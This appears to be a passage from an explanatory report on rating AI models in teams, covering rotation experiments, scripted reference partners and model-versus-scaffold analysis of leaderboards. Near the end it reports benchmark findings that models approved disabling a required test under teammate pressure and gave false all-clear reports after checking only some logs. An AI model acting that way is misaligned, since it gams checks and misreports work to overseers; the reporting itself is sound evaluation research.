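Two newcomers who always play together therefore receive the same changes and keep identical ratings, even if one of them does all the work. Their matches provide evidence only about the pair's total, so the uncertainty about either player should never fall below 8.33/√2, or 5.9. But TrueSkill stores the two uncertainties separately and doesn't record that the estimates are linked. Both uncertainties keep falling as the pair plays more matches, which makes the ratings look precise even though the matches can't show which player is better.

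*The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) criticises TrueSkill for ignoring interactions within a team. *TrueSkill 2* (2018) presents Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill, which also uses information beyond wins and losses, including whether a player belongs to a squad and how many kills the player scored. Individual statistics such as kill counts can distinguish two players who always play on the same team, provided the statistics capture what each player contributes.

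### Every model with every partner

Unlike a coach or a matchmaking system, AI testers can try every combination of team members. *GPTNT* (Parekh, McCallum and colleagues, 2026) did this with the video game Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes. One player, the Defuser, can see and handle a bomb covered in puzzles. The other, the Expert, has the manual for solving them but can't see the bomb, so the two have to talk.

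Parekh and colleagues first paired each of five models with a copy of itself to defuse bombs with three or four puzzles in real time. No model defused any bombs, while ten pairs of people averaged 2.8 out of ten. Rotation would have revealed little on a test that every team fails, so for the rotation the researchers put one puzzle on each bomb and stopped the clock while the models were composing their responses. Each of the 25 pairings tried the same 110 bombs once. The next table shows the percentage that each pairing defused, with Defusers in columns and Experts in rows. Newer models have since outperformed all five, so the differences between pairings matter more than the percentages themselves.

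| Expert | Defuser: Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 | InternVL 3.5 | Qwen3.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 37.3 | 36.4 | 10.9 | 16.4 | 28.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 40.9 | 20.9 | 33.6 | 6.4 | 11.8 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.7 | 13.6 | 38.2 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 20.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 20.9 | 19.1 | 22.7 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 22.7 | 8.2 | 10.9 | 15.5 |
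| Average | 31.5 | 20.5 | 30.7 | 8.9 | 12.7 | 20.9 |

A model's success rate as Defuser can double or triple depending on its partner. Sonnet's ranges from 20.9% to 40.9%, and Gemini's from 11.8% to 37.3%. A test with a single partner could therefore mislead. With Sonnet as Expert, Gemini does about as well as GPT-5.2 (37.3% against 36.4%), but with Qwen as Expert, it succeeds only about half as often (11.8% against 22.7%).

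The averages show that the Defuser matters more than the Expert. With InternVL as the Defuser, no Expert could raise the score above 12.7%. The Defuser's average accounts for 68% of the variation among the 25 scores, and the Expert's for 15%. The remaining 17% comes from pair effects and chance. With 110 bombs per pairing, chance alone would produce about 7 of those 17 points. Some of the rest arises because even a good Expert can add few points to a Defuser that rarely succeeds.

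The evidence for any particular pair effect is weak. Gemini did better with InternVL as its Expert (19.1%) than with GPT-5.2 (13.6%), although GPT-5.2 is the better Expert on average. Parekh and colleagues suggest that some models' communication styles are more compatible than others, but they leave testing this to later work because the sample is small. The gap is only six bombs out of 110, which could easily be luck.

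A model has no single score in this game because it can be better at one role than the other. GPT-5.2 averaged 30.7% as Defuser and 20.7% as Expert, while Gemini was slightly better as Expert. The researchers rotated the models through both roles as well as through teams. Rotating them through teams alone would have blurred these differences.

Models also did somewhat better with copies of themselves, averaging 24.4% across the five self-pairings and 20.0% across the twenty mixed ones. Every model counts equally in both averages. Testing each model only with itself would therefore overstate how well it works with others. The difference is modest compared with that for older game-playing agents trained by trial and error, which did much worse with unfamiliar partners than with their own copies. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) contrasts those agents with language models playing Hanabi,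 a cooperative card game. Teams of one stronger model and one to four copies of a weaker one tended to score between the levels each model reached with only its own copies, though the paper calls this evidence preliminary.

### Rating models from mixed teams

Larger teams make it harder to run every combination. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in teams of five that had to schedule meetings. Each agent manages one person's private calendar. Five meetings arrive one at a time, each with three participants, and a meeting counts as scheduled only if all three put it in the same slot. Agents negotiate by message, and moving an existing errand carries a penalty.

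Four of the models played in all 270 games, while Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro each filled the fifth spot in 90. Because these three worked with the same four teammates, their results can be compared directly. When every errand cost the same to move, Qwen scheduled 93.3% of its meetings, DeepSeek 89.6% and Llama 77.0%. When costs varied, Qwen's lead over Llama shrank from 16 points to 2, so a rating from these games depends on the task as well as on the teammates.

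The four regulars are harder to tell apart because, like the Sedins, they always appear together, so whole-game results can't separate them. It helps that the three participants change from meeting to meeting and that Zou and colleagues score each agent only on the meetings it attends.

Even so, the simple averages understate the differences between agents, because any two teammates share, on average, half of their meetings. Suppose one agent causes 20% of its meetings to fail and the others never make a mistake. The careless agent has a success rate of 80%, but its teammates have 90% instead of 100% because they attended some of the failed meetings. The averages show a gap of 10 points, while the real gap is 20. Fitting an equation to the attendance list for each meeting, as adjusted plus-minus does for stretches of a game, would recover the whole gap.

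Zou and colleagues use OpenSkill, a rating system related to TrueSkill, for the public leaderboard. They treat each game as a contest among the team's five members, rather than rating the team as a unit, and update each model's separate ratings for coordination, cost and privacy. A model gains by doing better than its teammates in the same game. A model whose clear messages help all five members equally therefore gains no advantage, although Weidmann and Deming's method would pick out that kind of member.

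A model can also score well on such ratings for behaviour that hurts its team. GPT-5.4 Mini revealed relatively little about its calendar, which helps its privacy rating. But it mentioned its own costs or constraints in only 6.3% of the messages that Zou and colleagues checked, compared with 29.2% for the other models, so its teammates had less information for sharing the burden fairly.

### What rotation costs and what it averages over

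Rotating people is slow and expensive. Weidmann and Deming paid $100 to everyone who completed the study, or $25,500 for the 255 people in the final sample. Of the 434 people who finished the solo tests, 274 came to both laboratory sessions. The researchers also had to prepare five versions of each task so that nobody saw the same problem twice. By comparison, CalBench's 270 games cost about $367 in fees to model providers, or $1.36 a game. Parekh and colleagues put the fees for all their experiments at about $3,000.

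Beyond their price, copies of a model have the advantage of starting with the same skills, so one model can work in a hundred teams at once without fatigue. Testers can give every team identical problems and can pair a model with itself, which is impossible with a person. Using a hundred times as many teams also cuts the random error to a tenth, so the noise that kept Weidmann and Deming from scoring individuals need not prevent testers from scoring a model.

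Even at low prices, testers with more than a handful of models have to choose which teams to run, because the number of possible teams grows so quickly. With two roles, a sixth model would add 11 pairings to the GPTNT table, or 1,210 more runs. Twenty models can form 15,504 different teams of five.

Rotating members between teams gives an average over the partners that testers included, so the result depends partly on which partners they chose. *TeamBench* (2026) splits tasks among agents with separate roles. In tests that mixed models across roles, the agents that checked the work accepted 49.4% of the submissions that should have failed. Individual models ranged from 36% to 77%, and the paper describes the 49.4% rate as "a property of our sampled role-mixing distribution, not of any single model".

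An average can also hide how well a model does with its best partner. Gemini averaged 20.5% as Defuser but reached 37.3% with Sonnet. If Parekh and colleagues had left Sonnet out as an Expert, Gemini's average would have dropped by about 4 points and GPT-5.2's by less than 1.5, although neither model would have changed.

Leaving out self-pairings can reverse a ranking. Without them, GPT-5.2's average as Expert falls from 20.7% to 16.4%, while InternVL's rises from 17.5% to 18.6%. This happens because GPT-5.2 is a strong Defuser and InternVL is a weak one, and each is removed only from its own list of partners. With the three Defusers that remain on both lists, GPT-5.2 still leads, 19.7% to 17.3%.

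If all the partners are AI systems, the average may also be a poor measure of how well the system works with people. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) notes that researchers usually judge teamwork by pairing agents with artificial partners, but seldom check whether the rankings hold with human ones. It describes a planned study to check this with 100 participants, each of whom will play alone and with four types of agent.

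A rating based on rotating models between teams goes out of date when the pool of models changes. As stronger models join, every model's average partner improves, so an old model's score can rise even though the model hasn't changed. Scores from different years are comparable only if testers keep some of the partners the same.

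## Experiments that give every system the same partner

Testers can give every system the same partner instead of rotating partners. This *reference partner* may be an AI agent, a person who follows a script, or a scaffold. If two systems do the same tasks with the same partner, neither can score higher just because its partner is stronger.

The design works by subtraction. Suppose that a team's score is the sum of four things:

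score = system's average contribution + partner's average contribution + pair effect + chance

If systems A and C each work with a reference partner R, the difference between their scores is

(A − C) + (pair effect of A with R − pair effect of C with R) + chance

When testers compare systems, R's own contribution cancels out, and adding runs reduces the influence of chance. Adding runs doesn't remove the pair effects, so a system that happens to suit R will look better than it is. The design also measures only differences between systems. If the pairs are drawn as points and lines, they form a star with R at the centre. A star has no loops, so testers need at least one solo test to determine any system's own level.

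### Students with scripted teammates

In 2015 the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), the OECD's international survey of students' skills, tested collaboration by giving students computer-simulated teammates. Graesser, Foltz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Challenges of Assessing Collaborative Problem Solving* that the experts who developed the framework wanted to score the individual, not the group. Computer agents let them put each student into several differently composed groups within a short test, so PISA's reference partner was a set of simulated teammates.

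In each scenario, the student exchanged chat messages with one or more simulated teammates to solve a problem. A scenario lasted 5 to 20 minutes, according to *Utilising technology in the assessment of collaboration* (Shaw and Child, 2017). In a "jigsaw" task, for example, each teammate had different information, and the student had to collect it. The student chose each message from a list of typically four replies instead of writing it. Sometimes a teammate misunderstood something or suggested a misleading strategy, and the student had to deal with it.

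The designers had decided beforehand which reply was best, and sometimes gave partial credit for a second one. Each item counted toward one of 12 skills, each of which paired one of three parts of collaboration with one of four stages of problem solving. Of the three parts, maintaining a shared understanding carried 40–50% of the weight, organising the group 30–35%, and taking action to solve the problem 15–30%. In the original framework, a student who answered requests and acted when prompted met the standard, and one who also took the initiative exceeded it.

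Shaw and Child found that the tasks did require students to pool information and handle disagreement, but they had two main objections. The computer has no stake in the result, so the student and teammates don't share an outcome as members of a real group do. Also, choosing among four replies tests whether students recognise a good contribution, not whether they can think of one.

Herborn, Stadler and colleagues (2020), in *The assessment of collaborative problem solving in PISA 2015*, provide a partial answer to the first objection. They obtained the original tasks and replaced the computer agents with classmates. They told students which kind of partner they had. Among 386 students, performance did not differ significantly between the two kinds of partner, although students took more actions when they worked with a person. The study can't answer the second objection, because the classmates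 also had to choose from preset replies. (The partner is only one part of a test's validity. Stadler, Herborn and colleagues (2020) investigated the validity of the PISA tasks in a paper with the same main title.)

Similar averages also don't show that the same students would do well with both kinds of partner. The averages could match even if half the students did better with computers and half did better with classmates, and the individual scores would then be misleading. To rule this out, researchers have to test the same people with both.

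### People who lead AI teams

In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested 249 people as leaders. Each led six groups of three human followers and six groups of three AI followers running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. About half the leaders started with the human groups. For those groups, the researchers used the rotation method from Weidmann and Deming's earlier experiment.

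The groups solved puzzles such as identifying a strange fish's species and the virus it had. Each member received eight clues, four of them private. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to collect the clues and then divide 100 points among five possible answers. The score was higher the closer this division was to the correct one. A leader one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while one equally far below average solved 10%.

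The leader's identity explained 57% of the variation in group performance with AI followers and 50% with people. Weidmann and colleagues overstate this slightly when they say that identity alone explains more than half of the variation on both tests. With six groups per leader, identity would appear to explain about a sixth of the variation even if all leaders were equally good. The paper's other estimate allows for this. It finds that a one-standard-deviation better leader raises group performance by about 0.65 standard deviations, which corresponds to 42% of the variance.

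Leaders' average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.67. This understates how closely the two skills are related, because each average also contains luck, and luck on one test has nothing to do with luck on the other. The standard correction is

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that does not come from chance. The corrected correlation was 0.81, so the reliabilities must average about 0.67/0.81, or 0.83. The researchers also removed the part of each score that leaders' "hard skills" could explain, such as how well they solved similar puzzles alone. The observed correlation was then 0.52 and the corrected one 0.69.

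The corrected figures show how closely the two tests measure the same thing, but an employer who uses the AI test still gets a score that partly reflects luck. If both tests are equally reliable, that score should correlate at about 0.74 (0.81 × √0.83) with a person's real skill at leading people in this task. For the part of that skill beyond hard skills, the correlation would be about 0.60.

Groups with AI followers reproduced only part of the role that emotion plays in human groups. Leaders who used more positive language did better with people, but the link was much weaker with AI. Skill at reading emotions correlated with success at 0.45 in human groups and 0.37 in AI groups, though that difference could be due to chance. Some leaders also said that strong human followers were better at filtering information and sometimes gave advice on strategy. The task may suit AI followers unusually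 well, since a follower mainly has to report clues accurately. The correlation between leaders' results with AI and with people might be lower for a job that requires motivating tired or reluctant people.

The AI test cost $23 per participant, compared with $114 for the human one, and nobody had to gather a group of people at the same time.

### Teammates who steer the conversation

Free conversation avoids PISA's preset replies but may produce too little evidence. If everyone in a group agrees, the test can't measure how a person handles conflict. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills*, Globerson, Keeling and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this with an "Executive LLM", a single language model that writes all the AI teammates' lines and steers the discussion toward a chosen skill. To test conflict resolution, it can have one teammate start a disagreement and keep it going until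 the person has shown how they deal with it.

The researchers collected 373 conversations from 188 people, each with three AI teammates. When the model steered toward conflict resolution, 85% of conversations contained enough evidence to score that skill. For project management, the figure was 92.4%. Both rates were significantly higher than with unsteered AI teammates. Telling people to pay attention to the skill had no significant effect.

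However, steering makes the partner less uniform. Everyone's teammates get the same instructions, but one person may face a harder argument than another. More evidence also doesn't guarantee a more accurate score. To test this, Globerson and colleagues had Google's model Gemini imitate people at set skill levels, and the scores from steered conversations were closer to those levels. But Gemini also played the teammates and rated the conversations, using the same scoring guide in all three roles. It may recognise its own imitation of a skilled person more easily than a real one. Two human experts who rated real conversations agreed only moderately with each other, and the AI rater agreed with them to about the same degree.

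### A difficult teammate for AI agents

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 AI models with a scripted teammate. The paper compares this teammate to the "confederate" in psychology experiments, an actor who behaves the same way with every participant so that any difference in behaviour comes from the participant.

The benchmark has 240 tasks, each of which puts the model in a team of two to five. In one, the model has to write a function without changing the project's tests, but one of the tests is faulty and no correct function can pass it. The scripted teammate is a technical lead who wants every test to pass before a release. The lead asks the model to mark the faulty test as an expected failure, then offers a loophole, and finally offers to make the change itself. The lead's lines are all fixed in advance, and AI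 judges decide which comes next by labelling the model's last reply, for example as "complies" or "challenges". The model passes if the tests stay unchanged and it reports the faulty one honestly.

Each model first does a task alone with all the facts, and the task counts toward its score only if it succeeds. This keeps a model's weakness at coding or medicine from looking like a weakness at teamwork. The model then usually does the task in a calm team, where the scripted teammate behaves well, and in a team where that teammate causes a problem. (In one group of tasks, where the model takes over a weaker model's flawed work, it does the original task itself instead of working in a calm team.)

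The calm team matters because dividing information among several agents itself lowers performance. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found that success fell by an average of 22.9 points when they spread the necessary facts across a team instead of giving them all to one model. Without the calm team, Wu and colleagues would have attributed this kind of loss to the difficult teammate.

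Models scored lower with the difficult team than with the calm one, and the drop ranged from 20.2 points for Gemini 4 Argon to 46.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The next table shows these two models and three others. Its last column converts the average scores into logits, the log-odds units used in item response theory.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Calm team | Difficult teammate | Drop in points | Drop in logits |
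|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 230 | 96.8% | 76.6% | 20.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 227 | 95.9% | 71.0% | 24.9 | 2.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 201 | 88.1% | 59.9% | 28.2 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 202 | 86.1% | 39.4% | 46.6 | 2.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 129 | 64.6% | 19.1% | 45.5 | 2.0 |

With difficult teammates, DeepSeek V4 Pro's score drops by more than twice as many points as Gemini 4 Argon's, but the two drops are about the same in logits. Gemini starts near 100%, where a large change in ability moves the percentage only a little. The conversion to logits is rough, because each score averages very different tasks and small errors in a score near 100% change its logit a lot. Still, the larger drop in points is only weak evidence that DeepSeek copes worse with difficult teammates in particular, since it was already well behind in the calm team.

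The solo requirement creates another problem because each model is scored on its own set of tasks. gpt-oss-120b's score rests on 129 tasks and GPT-6 Astra's on 238. Tasks that more models fail alone also tend to be harder in a team, so weak models are not tested on some of the hardest ones. Wu and colleagues estimated how each model would have done on the tasks left out of its score, using a statistical model similar to those in item response theory. The ten highest scores fell by 0.1 points on average and the rest by 1.8. No model moved more than two places in the ranking, so this bias is small.

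The scoring rule matters more in some tasks, such as the negotiations, where the goal is to find the division of goods worth most to both sides together. The leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found it every time when they worked alone and 84% of the time with a calm teammate. When the teammate pushed for a different division and threatened to leave, they fully passed only 14% of the time, but the deals they made were still worth 95% of the best possible total. In one case, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted a division worth 37 points instead of 39 because the other side threatened to walk away, which many people would call reasonable.

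### One programmer for every researcher

A reference partner can also do the part of a job that testers don't want to measure. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) wanted to measure how well AI models choose experiments and interpret the results, separately from how well they write code, so they split the work between two agents. The "Researcher", the model being tested, describes an experiment in words. The "Coder", always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports what happened. Two AI monitors check the messages in both directions to keep each agent to its role.

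To compare models with people, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each of the eight tasks, and gave them the same Coder and the same budget of 40 hours on one graphics processor. They did not tell the Coder whether it was working for a person or a model.

The main measure is how much computing time a Researcher needs to reach a given result. If the expert's run takes 40 hours and the model's takes 20, the model has a "compute multiplier" of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison is strict in one respect, because it compares the model's average over repeated runs with the best expert attempt at each task.

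Splitting the job might have put the models at a disadvantage, since a Researcher never sees the code. To check, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 do the whole job itself. Its multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it worked through the Coder. The difference is well within random variation, but the confidence interval for the ratio of the two figures runs from 0.69 to 1.67, so splitting the job could still cause a sizeable loss or gain.

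This check covers only one pairing, in which the Researcher and the Coder are the same model. In the bomb-defusing game GPTNT, models did somewhat better with copies of themselves than with other models. Claude Opus 4.8 may similarly understand instructions from another Claude model more easily than instructions from a GPT model or a person. If so, part of Claude Opus 5.5's lead comes from the choice of Coder. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that the multiplier is relative to a fixed Coder and that a different Coder could change the results. Running the best few models and some of the experts with a Coder from another company would show how much the results depend on the Coder.

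### The same game with different partners

A standard task is not enough to measure one system's capability if its partners change too. In *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play six games from behavioural economics. They then tested whether a model's behaviour in the games predicted how well teams built from it would analyse data and write a scientific report.

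In the "weakest-link" game, each of ten players chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and receives twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own. If all ten choose 10, everyone gets 10. If nine choose 10 and one chooses 0, the nine get −10. Here, a model's partners are copies of itself. Players see earlier rounds, so the model's effort depends on what those copies have done. The game therefore measures how a group of identical agents behaves, which is useful to someone who plans to deploy such a group, but it doesn't show how the model would act with nine fixed partners.

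The results are also hard to interpret. Models that made more effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but the reports were less complete and of lower quality. In another game, where players take units from a common pool, an increase of one standard deviation in the amount taken predicted a rise of 0.65 in report quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a version of the same game with penalties, it predicted a fall of 0.52. Such large, opposite effects from similar games suggest that the analysis can't separate the effect of one game from that of the other, much as it is hard to use plus-minus ratings to separate two hockey players who are always on the ice together. When Kumar and colleagues estimated the models' behaviour and its effects in two separate steps, the figures shrank to 0.42 and −0.26.

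The most consistent finding comes from a game in which players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work. Models that withdrew more produced worse reports on all three measures. Kumar and colleagues describe this as a sign that cooperative models do better, though they claim only that the games predict results, not that cooperativeness causes them. But the amount withdrawn is an ambiguous measure of cooperation. If all ten players withdraw 5 units, each group produces 1,000 × 0.75 × 0.5⁵, or 23, which is short of the required 50. If all withdraw 6, each group produces 54 and everyone is rewarded. Withdrawing more is therefore cooperative up to 6 units and wasteful beyond that, and the average amount withdrawn doesn't distinguish the two.

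### Whether a ranking survives a change of partner

The main weakness of a reference partner is that another partner might produce a different ranking. In GPTNT, for example, two models that did about equally well with one partner were far apart with another.

Wu and colleagues found that differences between models can appear only when the team changes. In their main benchmark, the leading models passed at least 93% of the tests in which a single teammate pressed them to do something unsafe. The researchers then added teammates who supported the request. In a software task with one teammate asking, Claude Opus 5.5 approved the disabling of a required test in 22% of runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra never did. With sixteen teammates in favour, Fable 5.1 approved in 11% of runs and GPT-6 Astra still in none, so the two would have looked equally safe in a test with one teammate. Opus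 5.5's rate rose to between 43% and 48% with four or more supporters. It was only 8% when the requester's fifteen colleagues stayed neutral, so the increase came from the added pressure and not from team size alone.

The amount of work that partners produce can also affect the results. When Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had to check their teammates' logs for misconduct, they never gave a false all-clear with one or four teammates. With sixteen, they did so in 74% of runs, making claims about all the logs after opening only some of them.

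Using several reference partners reduces the problem. Suppose pair effects typically add or subtract 5 points. Two equally good systems will then typically differ by about 7 points (5 × √2) with any single partner, even after thousands of runs. With four unrelated partners, the typical difference between the systems' average scores falls to about 3.5 points. Four partners from the same company might share the same habits, and the difference would then shrink less.

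The partners also need a suitable level of skill. A very strong partner hides the differences between weaker systems under the best-member rule, and a very weak partner hides the differences between stronger ones under the weakest-link rule. A scripted partner avoids this problem but can respond only in ways its designers planned, so a system that finds an unexpected way to calm an angry colleague may get no credit for it.

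Scripts do have the advantage of staying the same. A company may change or withdraw an AI partner it hosts, and then nobody can repeat the test exactly. Open-weight models reduce this risk because testers can keep their own copy. But even an unchanged partner becomes less realistic as people start to work with newer systems. When testers replace it, they can run some systems with both the old partner and the new one to measure how much of any change in scores comes from the switch.

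Following the leadership study, testers could check a reference partner before relying on it by running a small group of systems with both that partner and a random rotation of realistic partners, then comparing the two rankings. This would cost far less with AI systems than it did with the study's 249 people. The group would need to include systems from several developers, because a partner that produces the correct ranking within one family of models may still give that family an advantage over others.

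## Leaderboard data on models and the software around them

Public leaderboards hold hundreds of results for models in different scaffolds (the software around a model), so an analyst can study how model and scaffold work together without paying for new runs. The SWE-bench Verified leaderboard also lists which of its 500 programming tasks each submission solved. But developers chose which model to submit in which scaffold, and nobody planned the combinations to make the effects of model and scaffold easy to separate.

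### Adding a scaffold's ability to a model's

The obvious starting point is the sum rule, applied to logits instead of percentages. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, give every model and every scaffold its own ability and add the two:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(model's ability + scaffold's ability − task's difficulty)))

This formula is the Rasch model with the agent's ability split into one part for the AI model and one for the scaffold. The same models and scaffolds appear in many combinations, so the formula can link leaderboards that share few complete agents. Ge and colleagues used it to put four programming benchmarks on one scale.

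To test the formula, the researchers left out some agents whose model and scaffold each appeared elsewhere in the data, then predicted which tasks those agents would solve. For pairs of one success and one failure from the left-out results on SWE-bench Verified, the formula assigned the success a higher probability 93% of the time. A forecast based only on how many agents solved each task did so 85% of the time.

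This result is weaker support for adding the abilities than it looks, because other rules did almost as well in a related test. Adding scored 0.939 on the same measure, while two rules that used only the ability of the agent's better part or only that of its worse part each scored 0.937. Much of the accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard, and any sensible rule can use that.

A second, more telling check uses Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work done in a computer terminal, whose makers ran many models in one fixed scaffold, Terminus 2. Ge and colleagues compared each model's ability in Terminus 2 with the model ability their formula estimated from all scaffolds, and found a correlation of 0.974. However, the Terminus 2 runs went into both estimates, and the average model had run in only about two other scaffolds. Bulut removed the Terminus 2 runs from the second estimate and repeated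 the comparison for 25 models. The correlation was still 0.95, so the formula seems to capture something about the model that holds across scaffolds.

The estimates of scaffold ability are less reliable. Ge and colleagues rated 72 scaffolds, but 46 of them appeared only once, and those that appeared with a strong model tended to get high ratings. The researchers also warn that model and scaffold abilities may no longer add together as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

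### Scaffolds that change places

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports cases on SWE-bench Verified where the sum rule seems to fail. It uses leaderboard results to compare two scaffolds, each paired with the same two models. If abilities simply add up, one scaffold should lead the other by the same amount with both models. But an agent from the company EPAM solved 95 more tasks than the scaffold SWE-agent when both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and only 51 more when both used Claude 4 Sonnet, a difference of 44 tasks.

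Liu and colleagues tested nine such mismatches, and six were significant after correction for the number of tests. In two cases the scaffolds' ranking reversed when the model changed, with EPAM's agent beating Agentless and AutoCodeRover on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but losing to both on GPT-4o.

A scaffold's lead, counted in tasks solved, can differ between models and still fit the sum rule of Ge and colleagues, which adds logits. An extra logit adds fewer solved tasks for a model that already solves most of them, so the lead can shrink even when the rule holds exactly. A reversal, where the scaffold that leads with one model trails with another, is stronger evidence against the rule because no change of scale can turn it into a constant lead.

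Both reversals depend on one unstable result. The leaderboard has three submissions of EPAM's agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Liu and colleagues used the average, 263, which beat Agentless by only about a dozen tasks. Had they used the weakest submission, EPAM's agent would have solved fewer tasks than Agentless with both models. Using the best submission still left five significant mismatches, but the significance test covers only whether a mismatch would persist on other tasks, not whether it would persist if somebody ran the agents again.

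Liu and colleagues also fitted the sum rule to 20 combinations of 10 scaffolds and 7 models, and it explained 98.9% of the variation in scores. This result is no more decisive than the reversals, because the fit used 16 adjustable numbers to match 20 scores.

### One equation with a pair effect

Bulut puts both positions into one equation:

log-odds of success = model effect + scaffold effect + pair effect − task difficulty

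The model effect is how far a model is above or below the average model in ability, regardless of scaffold. The scaffold effect is the same measure for scaffolds. The pair effect is what remains of a run's ability after accounting for those two effects. Task difficulty has one part that depends on the software project the task comes from and another specific to the task.

Bulut treats each kind of effect as a set of draws from a bell curve centred on zero, and estimates the width of each curve. Squaring a width gives a variance, and the "split" is each of the three variances as a percentage of their total. If the variance of the pair effects is zero, the equation reduces to Ge and colleagues' formula, so Bulut tested their formula by setting that variance to zero and checking how much worse the equation fitted. On SWE-bench Verified the usual measure of misfit rose by 228, when a rise of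 about 4 would be significant. Terminal-Bench 2.0 gave a similar result, so abilities are not exactly additive on either leaderboard.

Bulut considers the departure small, and it is small compared with the differences between models. On SWE-bench Verified, the pair effects have a standard deviation of 0.54 logits, against 1.29 for the model effects. But a pair effect of 0.54 logits would raise an agent's chance of solving a task from 50% to 63%. Liu and colleagues report that the top thirty entries on the leaderboard lie within 8.8 points of each other, so a pair effect of ordinary size could easily change their order.

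The pair effect also reflects more than how well a model and a scaffold suit each other. On SWE-bench Verified, every run has its own pair effect, so it includes luck, data errors and any other differences between runs with the same labels, such as a newer version of the scaffold or a larger number of attempts. For example, one results file marked every task as failed for a Gemini 3 Pro run with a reported score of 69.6%. That file and one other broken one together raised the pair variance more than fivefold until Bulut removed them.

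### Where models and scaffolds cross

On all 166 usable runs from SWE-bench Verified, the split is 53% for the model, 38% for the scaffold and 9% for the pair. This makes scaffolds look almost as important as models. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with only one model. (Bulut counts each of the 34 runs with an undisclosed model as a model of its own.)

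If a model and a scaffold appear only with each other, the results show only their combined effect, and the equation divides it according to the overall split. If such an agent is 2 logits better than average, the equation assigns about 1.06 logits to the model, 0.76 to the scaffold and 0.18 to the pair, regardless of which of them made the agent good. Ridge regression does much the same with two hockey players who are always on the ice together, except that it splits their combined effect evenly.

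Bulut therefore repeated the analysis on the "connected core" of the data. To find the core, one drops every run whose model has only one scaffold or whose scaffold has only one model, and repeats this until no such runs remain. The repetition is needed because dropping one run can leave another without a second model or scaffold. For example, suppose models A and B have each run in scaffolds S and T, and model C has run in T and U. Scaffold U has only one model, so C's run in U is dropped. That leaves C with only one scaffold, so its run in T is dropped too. The core is the four runs of A and B in S and T.

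The rule is stricter than it needs to be for comparing models. Two models that have run only in T can still be compared there, but nobody can tell how much of the difference is specific to T. The four results in the square can show whether A's lead over B changes with the scaffold.

The next table gives Bulut's splits, with 95% intervals where Bulut calculated them.

| Data | Runs | Models | Scaffolds | Model share | Scaffold share | Pair share |
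|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all runs | 166 | 111 | 65 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| Same, runs with one disclosed model | 109 | 59 | 39 | 68% | 24% | 7% |
| Same, connected core | 35 | 10 | 10 | 81% (54–93) | 14% (2–39) | 5% (2–14) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all runs | 143 | 55 | 45 | 88% (82–93) | 8% (4–14) | 4% (2–6) |
| Same, connected core | 98 | 26 | 18 | 91% | 5% | 4% |

The core of SWE-bench Verified is small, and its intervals are wide. If the scaffold share were 2%, the choice of scaffold would hardly matter on average, while a share of 39% would match the misleading figure from all runs.

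The rise in the model's share from 53% to 81% is partly a correction, but it also occurs because the ten models in the core happen to be further apart in ability. The total variance in ability is 3.14 across all runs and 6.27 in the core. Combining the core's scaffold and pair variances with the model variance from all runs changes the split to 59%, 30% and 11%. These percentages depend on which models and scaffolds are included, and adding a few very weak models would make every scaffold look less important.

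Terminal-Bench 2.0 provides better evidence. More than half of its models appear in several scaffolds, so the split barely changes when Bulut restricts the analysis to the core. Most submissions also include five attempts at each task, which averages out some of the luck that would otherwise count as a pair effect.

### Predicting a pair that nobody has run

If abilities roughly add up, an analyst can predict how a model will do in a scaffold it has never used. GSO, a benchmark on making programs run faster, tested every model in the same fixed scaffold, so it has no result for Claude Opus 4.6 in the scaffold ForgeCode. Ge and colleagues estimate the model's ability at 3.332, the scaffold's at 0.769 and the average difficulty of GSO's tasks at 2.907. The prediction for a task of average difficulty is

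3.332 + 0.769 − 2.907 = 1.194 logits, or 1/(1 + exp(−1.194)) = 77%

The same model would have a 43% chance with Claude Code, whose estimated ability is −0.713. Neither figure predicts the model's overall score on GSO, because the average difficulty leaves out tasks that no agent solved.

The new pair's own effect is unknown and could be positive or negative. With a standard deviation of 0.31 logits, which Bulut found on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the 95% range is 64% to 86%. With the SWE-bench core's standard deviation of 0.56 logits, it is 52% to 91%. The true uncertainty is larger because both abilities are estimates, and ForgeCode's was estimated on other kinds of task.

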